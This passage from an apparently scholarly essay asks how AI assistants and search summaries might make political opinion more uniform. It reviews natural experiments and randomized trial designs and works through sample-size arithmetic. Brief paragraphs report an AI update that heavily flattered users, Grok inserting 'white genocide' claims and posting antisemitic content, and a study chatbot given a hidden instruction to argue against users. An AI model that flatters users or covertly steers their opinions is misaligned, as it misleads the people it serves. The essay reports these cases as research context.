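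*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used these launches to compare traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where the summaries had not yet arrived. After the American launch, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. Wikipedia's data record a reader's language but not their country, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, which dilutes the measured effect. If American readers caused the entire drop relative to the German articles, their visits fell by roughly 14%. A poll that records where people live would avoid this dilution.

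For studying political opinion, the larger difficulty is that Google's AI Overviews seldom appear on political searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on 13.7% of queries overall and 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, but at much lower rates on politically sensitive subjects. Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews just launched in France*, found them on 52.63% of 100,000 keywords a few weeks after the French launch. A company that sells search-marketing tools ran that test, and its mix of keywords may differ from what people ordinarily type.

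Topics without summaries can provide a second comparison. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar comparison using Reddit. Google's summaries draw on ordinary Reddit communities but exclude those with adult content, so the study compares 70,683 communities that the summaries could cite with 34,329 excluded ones.

### Other events that change access or answers

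| Event | Who is exposed | Comparison group | Duration | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries reach a new country or language | Most people who search there | Places that still lack them | Permanent | National politics, few summaries on political topics |
| A school system or university provides an assistant | Its students and staff | Older students, or similar institutions without a deal | A year or more | Free versions that everyone can already use |
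| A phone gains a built-in assistant | Owners of compatible models | Owners of similar phones that lack it | Permanent | Owners who ignore the feature |
| An outage | Users of one assistant | Users of its rivals | Hours | Users who switch to a rival |
| A sudden change in a model | Users of one assistant | Users of its rivals | Hours to months | News that affects the two groups differently |

California State University announced in February 2025 that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. Estonia's AI Leap program, which began that September, covered about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. Estonian pupils one year ahead, who left school without the program, are a natural comparison group. But teenagers could already use ChatGPT for free, so the program may have changed how much they used it for schoolwork without changing how often they asked it about politics.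 Researchers would first have to show that the program increased political use.

A cleaner comparison is between owners of the iPhone 15 Pro and the ordinary iPhone 15. In December 2024, Apple let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT on the Pro but not on the ordinary model. Both had gone on sale in September 2023, so people who bought one before Apple announced the feature could not have chosen it for that reason. Pro buyers are probably richer, but difference-in-differences compares how much each group's opinions changed, which removes any constant gap between them. However, anyone could install the ChatGPT app, so the feature may have increased ChatGPT use very little.

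Outages are too short to change opinions. ChatGPT partly failed for more than ten hours on June 10, 2025, but someone who had to wait until evening to ask about a tax proposal probably didn't change their view of it because of the delay. Outages can still show what people use when an assistant is unavailable. If they turn to a search engine or a newspaper, the assistant was displacing a more varied source. If they turn to Gemini, removing one company's product hardly changes what they read, since the main assistants give such similar answers.

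Of these events, only changes to a model could test the effect of a particular kind of answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In principle, a strongly sycophantic assistant should push users' opinions apart, so opinions should have become more varied among ChatGPT users relative to Gemini users. But if a typical user asks about politics once a month, only about one in eight would have done so in four days. The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025 lasted much longer, though paying users could soon choose to go back to the old model.

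xAI's changes to Grok were sharper. In May 2025, an unauthorized edit to its instructions made it bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July, new instructions contributed to a burst of antisemitic posts, and xAI said the faulty code had been active for 16 hours. After the May episode, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts, so researchers can date later changes. Grok also answers in public on X, where people who never asked it anything read its replies, which makes non-users on X a poor comparison group. A better approach is to look within Grok's own users, at whether their opinions changed more on the subjects the edit affected than on others.

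### Why taking an assistant away may show nothing

Bans and outages take an assistant away from people who may have used it for months. On X, switching the algorithmic feed on changed political views but switching it off did not, and the same could happen with assistants. Suppose two people at 2 and 8 on an opinion scale start using an assistant whose answers are at 5, and they move to 2.6 and 7.4. The variance of their opinions falls from 9 to 5.8. If a government then blocks the assistant and both people keep their new opinions, surveys just before and after the block will both find a variance of 5.8. Researchers would conclude that the assistant had no effect, although it had removed more than a third of the variance.

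People who lose access to an assistant may keep the opinions they formed while using it, because they remember a fact they learned from it or still read a website it introduced them to. They may also replace it with another source that has similar content. Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024), in *Censorship in Democracy*, studied the effect of losing a source after the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. They collected 775,616 tweets about the war in Ukraine and compared those from five EU countries with those from Britain and Switzerland, which had not banned the outlets. Among people who had interacted with the outlets before the ban, the average pro-Russian slant fell by 63%.

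The ban's effect disappeared within two weeks. It was concentrated among the quarter of those users with the most pro-Russian slant, so the ban briefly narrowed the range of what people posted. Caesmann and colleagues found hints that the most active pro-Russian accounts then posted more, which may have filled the gap. They could not follow users for longer because Britain banned the outlets in the third week, which removed the comparison group.

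Losing and regaining access can also have different effects. In the Italian data, Bonabi and colleagues found that losing ChatGPT reduced programming output and the use of new programming languages, while regaining it mainly increased how much developers reviewed and discussed one another's work. A change in opinion after a ban would therefore be informative, especially if the spread of opinions widened again, but finding no change would be weak evidence, so launches are a better test than bans.

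### A study of the European launches

Google's late launch of AI Overviews in France lets researchers test their effect twice. Austria, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland got the summaries in their main languages in March 2025, sixteen months before France did. If the summaries homogenize opinion, the variance of opinion in those eight countries should fall relative to France by mid-2026, and the gap should close once French users have had the summaries for about as long. A coincidence could produce one of these changes but is less likely to produce both.

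The study would cover adults in all nine countries, including people who do not vote or rarely search. It would need surveys that ask the same questions in every country before March 2025, between March and early July 2026, and in autumn 2027. Researchers can no longer collect the first two, so those would have to come from existing surveys. They should leave out the first weeks after the French launch because the rollout was gradual, according to Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026). The last survey should come well after France's presidential election in April 2027, since a campaign can make opinions diverge by itself.

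Researchers would choose eight policy questions, with answer scales of at least five points, on subjects where summaries appear often, and another eight on subjects where summaries are rare. To find these subjects, they would enter several hundred ordinary questions in each language and record how often a summary appeared and what position it took. They would also survey how often people read the summaries. If few French people read them by 2027, the second half of the test fails whatever happens to opinion.

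The main estimate is the change in log variance in the eight countries minus the change in France, averaged over the first set of questions. As a placebo test, researchers would repeat the calculation on the second set, where the summaries should have had little effect. They would also repeat it for pairs of years before 2025, treating each country in turn as if it were the one without summaries. If these comparisons often produce differences of 5%, a difference of that size in 2026 would not be evidence that the summaries had an effect. This second placebo test matters because France is the only comparison country, and its governments fell in December 2024 and September 2025.

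If 60% of people read the summaries, as in the Pew survey of Americans, and the pull by mid-2026 is 0.05, the variance in the eight countries should fall by about 6% relative to France. With 3,000 respondents per country in each period, and eight questions that overlap enough to carry only as much information as five unrelated ones, the margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points. Researchers should commit in advance to counting the result against homogenization if people did read the summaries and the estimated change is −1.5% or higher, which puts the whole margin of error at or above −5%.

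A fall of 6% on both sets of questions would also be evidence against the summaries as the cause. A gap that opened by 2026 and stayed open after French users had caught up would be too, unless far fewer of them read the summaries. With a pull of 0.02, the expected fall is only 2.4%, which this study could not distinguish from zero. The study would also miss any effect of ChatGPT and other chatbots, which people in all nine countries could use throughout.

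## Randomized field experiments and the sample sizes they need

Researchers don't assign the comparison group in a natural experiment, so a political crisis in France could distort the study of Google's launches. Random assignment avoids this problem because two large groups formed this way differ only by chance. Researchers cannot make people consult an assistant about politics for months, but they can offer it to a randomly chosen group, which is called an encouragement design.

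### Offering an assistant and measuring its use

Suppose researchers survey the opinions of people who rarely use assistants, then randomly split them into two equal groups. One group gets a six-month subscription to an ordinary assistant and one question a week about current politics to look up with it. The other group gets a video subscription and the same questions, which they can look up wherever they like. Both groups need the questions because following politics more closely may change people's opinions even without an assistant.

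The researchers then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the assistant. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem that people choose whether to use one. Suppose 70% of the first group and 40% of the second end up asking an assistant about politics. If doing so moves opinions by 0.1 SD, the groups will differ by only 0.03 SD, because the offer changed the behavior of only 30% of people. Dividing recovers the effect of use:

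effect of use = effect of the offer / difference in the share who use it

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, some participants were given a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income when the conversation allowed. Being given this chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 SD and raised the share of people who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who encountered one was therefore about 0.07 SD.

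The division assumes that the offer affects opinions only by changing how much people use an assistant, and that it leads nobody to use one less. The result applies only to people whose use depended on the offer. Enthusiasts who would have used an assistant anyway may react differently.

A similar calculation gives the spread of opinion. Suppose that in the group without the offer, 5% of people use an assistant and score 9 or 10 on the opinion scale, while 6% have the same scores but don't use one. In the group with the offer, the figures are 7% and 3%. Among the 30% whose use depended on the offer, the share at 9 or 10 is (7 − 5)/30, or about 7%, with the assistant and (6 − 3)/30, or 10%, without it. Repeating this for every point on the scale gives the distributions of opinion with and without the assistant, and the standard deviation of each.

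### Why free access may not be enough

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an encouragement experiment that randomized 1,476 university students in Beijing who did not already have a way around China's internet censorship. About two-thirds got a free tool that opened blocked websites for 18 months, and about two-thirds of those students also got encouragement to read foreign news.

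Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, and they spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Among students who won a free video subscription in the same way, 86% activated it within a week, so students had not simply overlooked the offer of the tool.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news outlets, which had no visible effect. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 by answering a quiz question whose answer was on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Among those who had activated the tool, reading time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the tool when the experiment ended. They also became more skeptical of the Chinese government. On an index of all the outcomes,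 the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

Chen and Yang also sent the encouragement to some students who had no tool, to check whether the newsletters and quizzes changed opinions by themselves. Such an effect would have violated the first assumption behind the division.

People given free assistants could show the same lack of interest in politics. During the eight weeks, the 3,160 people in the trial by Velez and colleagues had 202,521 conversations on the researchers' platform. Only 1,501 of these, about one for every two people, were about the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers had chosen basic income as the persuasive chatbot's topic because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the people assigned to that chatbot had seen it mentioned. The share reached 60% after the researchers added economic news and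 suggested questions to the platform.

A trial of ordinary assistants therefore needs one group that gets only access and another that is also encouraged to ask about politics. The first group shows the effect of making assistants widely available, and the second shows the effect of reading their political answers. If the first group's opinions hardly change and the second group's converge, assistants could homogenize opinion but mostly don't, because people rarely ask them about politics.

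Payments can keep people involved for months. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that similar quiz payments produced high and lasting compliance in experiments that asked Fox News viewers to watch CNN and South Africans to listen to fact-checking podcasts. The paper's own experiment, run during the 2024 US elections, withheld $5 of each prize until the participant completed the next survey. Researchers have also used encouragement to study AI. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) encouraged econometrics students in Chile to use a course assistant before their midterm exam.

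But someone who looks up one fact for a prize may read less of an answer than someone who wants to know how to vote. Researchers should therefore keep measuring opinions after the payments end, when people who still use the assistant do so by choice.

### The long trials so far

Most trials of repeated chatbot use have studied wellbeing. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Loneliness dropped slightly, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused the drop.

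In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They randomly assigned some people to discuss UK policy debates and others to discuss personal matters, but the outcomes they report are attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not opinions on the policies.

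One of their results still suggests that an experiment with a single conversation can miss an effect of regular use. After a month, belief that AI is conscious was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had talked to a model that tried to build a relationship than among people who had talked to a more distant model. In a separate trial with only one conversation, the researchers found no such difference a month later.

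*Tailored to you* (2026) tested whether personalized models affect people differently from an ordinary model. Its 992 participants asked for advice daily for five days, which is too short to show whether a small political effect would accumulate.

The trial by Velez and colleagues is the longest of these and the only one that measured political opinions. Their chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against whatever each person already thought, which should have narrowed the spread of opinion. Compared with people who had an unmodified assistant, those who had opposed a basic income moved 0.057 SD toward it, and those who had supported it moved 0.022 SD away. The two camps ended up about 0.08 SD closer together, a small change for eight weeks of deliberate effort. However, the comparison group also had an assistant, so the trial measures the effect of the hidden instruction, not of using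 an assistant.

Companies can run much larger trials on their own products. *The Washington Post* randomly added AI answers to its website's search results for 38 days in the fall of 2024. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 37,561 readers. The share of readers who encountered at least one of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%, and pairs of readers had more topics in common. Each reader's own mix also broadened, from an effective number of 4.6 topics to 5.6.

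AI answers thus made what people read more alike without narrowing it, although every answer drew on one newspaper's archive. Lee and colleagues measured topics, not opinions, and they inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited. If the newspaper had also surveyed a few thousand of the readers, the same experiment could have tested whether AI answers made their opinions more alike.

### What to compare an assistant with

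Researchers have to decide what the comparison group gets, and each choice answers a different question.

| Comparison group | What the difference shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The effect of having an assistant at all | Many people already use one |
| Web search | The effect of getting a finished answer instead of links | Search pages now include AI answers |
| An assistant with a different default | The effect of a company's decision about how its assistant answers | It doesn't show what assistants in general do |
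| An assistant that presents several views | Whether a change in design preserves variety | Users may remember only the first view |

The first comparison is becoming harder to make, since about half of US adults already use chatbots. Researchers could pay users to stop, but as with bans, opinions that have already changed may not change back. Recruiting people who have never used a chatbot avoids this problem, but there are fewer of them every year, and they probably differ more and more from everyone else.

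The second comparison is the fairest test of whether assistants reduce the variety of opinion more than the sources they replace. Luettgau and colleagues used web search as the comparison in their British trial. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compared a chatbot that drew on official voter information with an ordinary digital voter guide before California's November 2024 votes. The chatbot improved people's answers to detailed questions about the ballot initiatives.

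Researchers could use the third to test directly whether it matters that everyone gets the same answers. They could give everyone in one group the same assistant and give each member of another group one of several assistants that take different positions. The variance model predicts that the second group would converge almost as much as the first.

The proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* combines the first and last comparisons. It would split 600 to 900 participants into three groups for six months. One group would get no tool, another an ordinary assistant, and the third the same assistant instructed to present several perspectives, separate facts from values and point out uncertainty. Surveys at the start, after three months and after six months would cover eight to ten policy issues. The planned outcomes are changes in dislike of the other party and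 in an index of issue positions, but the answers could also show whether opinions converged.

### How many people a trial needs

A change in spread takes many people to detect. If opinions follow a bell curve, the difference in log SD between two groups of n people each has a standard error of about

√(1/n)

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. If δ is the proportional fall in SD, each group therefore needs

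n = 2.8²/δ²

In the model from the section on population spread, a pull of 0.05 reduces the SD by 5% if everyone uses the assistant and by 2% if 40% of people do. Detecting a 5% fall takes about 3,100 people per group, and detecting a 2% fall takes about 19,600. If an offer gets only a fifth of people to use the assistant, detecting the same pull takes about 78,000 people per group, 25 times as many as with full use.

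The required sample size also depends on how opinions are distributed. If answers are spread evenly across the scale, the trial needs only about 40% as many people as it would if they were normally distributed. If most people agree and a few hold very unusual views, it needs more, because a handful of respondents can change the SD.

Surveying participants before the trial reduces the sample size needed, because researchers can adjust for chance differences that already existed between the groups. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, six earlier measurements per person cut the standard error of the average effect from around 0.04 to 0.018. Halving a standard error by adding people takes four times as many participants.

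Adjusting for an earlier survey removes less chance variation from estimates of spread than from averages. If people's answers in two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, a group's averages in the two surveys also have a correlation of 0.8, so adjusting for the first removes 0.8² = 64% of the chance variation in the second. The group's two SDs have a correlation of only 0.64, so the adjustment removes 0.64² = 41%.

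Asking more questions helps more, because the SDs of different questions vary almost independently even when the answers are related. If answers to different questions correlate at 0.3, their SDs correlate at about 0.09, and averaging results across eight questions reduces the sampling variance by about four-fifths. This works only if the assistant affects all eight opinions.

| People needed in each group | 5% fall in SD | 2% fall in SD |
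|---|---|---|
| One question, asked once at the end | 3,100 | 19,600 |
| One question, asked before and after | 1,900 | 11,600 |
| Eight questions, asked before and after | 380 | 2,400 |

With 200 to 300 people in each group, the proposed six-month trial could detect a fall of about 16 to 20% on a single question. Using data from eight questions and the first survey, it could detect a fall of about 6 or 7%. That would be enough to detect a pull a little above 0.05 if everybody used the assistant as intended, which is unlikely over six months.

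Trials also have to recruit extra people because some drop out. Velez and colleagues lost 19% of their participants by the final survey, and Chen and Yang lost 24%. In both experiments, dropout was about equal across groups. Equal dropout matters even more for measuring spread than for measuring averages. If one in ten of the people more than two SDs from the average quit the assistant group and nobody else did, the group would lose less than half a per cent of its members, but its SD would fall by about 1.1%, over half of the effect that a large trial would be designed to detect.

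Recruitment may be the biggest constraint. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to get 3,160 people into their trial. At that rate, detecting a 2% fall would take about 62 million invitations with one question (39,200 people), or about 7.5 million with eight questions and an earlier survey (4,800 people).

The people who accept are also not typical. In the same trial, 52% of participants were registered Democrats and 16% were registered Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. A sample with so few Republicans will have too little variety of opinion from the start.

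### When participants influence one another

If researchers randomize individuals, spillover can shift opinions in the comparison group too, so the difference between the groups understates the effect. For public opinion, that spillover is part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Chen and Yang measured spillover by varying how many students in each dormitory room got the tool. When a student who was actively reading foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. They judged this too small to distort their comparison much. But in their model, if every student in the population had both the tool and the encouragement, even students who never read foreign news would end up informed. So an effect that is small in an experiment can be large when everyone is exposed, though facts may spread more easily than opinions.

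One remedy is to randomize whole groups whose members mostly talk to each other. School classes are the easiest to randomize because schools already choose software for all their pupils. Employers could assign different assistants to different offices. Randomizing towns would come closest to measuring effects on public opinion, but residents also talk to friends elsewhere.

People in the same town tend to think alike, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. If researchers survey m people per town and two residents' opinions have a correlation of r, a trial comparing average opinion needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as it would if opinions were independent. With 200 people per town and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 11 times as many. A trial comparing the spread of opinion needs only about 1.5 times as many, because the relevant correlation is roughly r². This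 raises the required sample from 2,400 people per group to 3,600, or 18 towns per group. This is a minimum, because opinions are already more varied in some towns than in others. Researchers should therefore pair similar towns and randomize within each pair.

The most informative design also varies the share of people who get the offer. Researchers could offer the assistant to nobody in some towns, a quarter of people in others and three-quarters in the rest, choosing people at random within each town. Suppose the SD of opinion is 2.00 in towns where nobody got the offer. In towns where three-quarters did, it is 1.90 among people with the assistant and 1.96 among those without it. Comparing these two groups suggests that the assistant reduced the SD by 3%. Comparing each group with the towns where nobody got the offer shows a 5% reduction among people with the assistant and a 2% reduction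 among people without it.

People in every town in a rich country already use assistants, so a town-level trial would test the effect of additional use. Researchers could also randomize encouragement to use assistants in a less common way, such as asking about local politics, which most people start out knowing little about.

### Consent and cooperation

If assistants homogenize opinion, a large trial would make its participants' opinions more alike. Researchers can limit the effects by avoiding the weeks before an election and, at the end, showing participants a range of views on the issues covered. In a trial of whole towns, the effects would also spread to people who never agreed to take part. Local officials could give permission, but that is weaker than individual consent.

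Testing an assistant's ordinary default requires little deception, because participants can know which product they are using. The experiment by Velez and colleagues required more, since they told participants that they might encounter persuasive information but hid the chatbot's instruction from them. The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. The researchers also set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations, which any trial lasting months would need.

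Chat logs linked to political opinions are very sensitive. The six-month proposal would record only the topics of people's questions by default and let participants opt out of logging at any time. Researchers can't tell from the topics alone which position the assistant took, so they would need separate consent to score the answers on each participant's own device and keep only the scores.

Researchers can do a lot without the companies' help. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant from two commercial models, with web search, voice and a way to import what a participant's usual assistant had stored about them. Participants could earn up to about $56 each over the eight weeks and the final survey, so paying 4,800 people at the same rates would cost up to about $270,000. But people know that such a platform is part of a study, and it can't exactly reproduce the default behavior of ChatGPT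 or Gemini.

Only AI companies can run randomized trials on their real users. They would have to randomly assign different defaults to consenting users and keep each version unchanged during the trial, or at least record every change. They would also have to send invitations inside the app, which could solve the recruitment problem, and let users share their logs with researchers. OpenAI cooperated on the four-week study of loneliness, and its employees were among the researchers. According to OpenAI, an ethics board approved that trial and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

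A trial of political influence could embarrass a company more than a trial about loneliness. Meta reportedly influenced the questions in the 2020 Facebook experiments, so the agreement should let outside researchers choose what to ask, hold the data and publish whatever they find. The company should commit to it before anyone knows the result.
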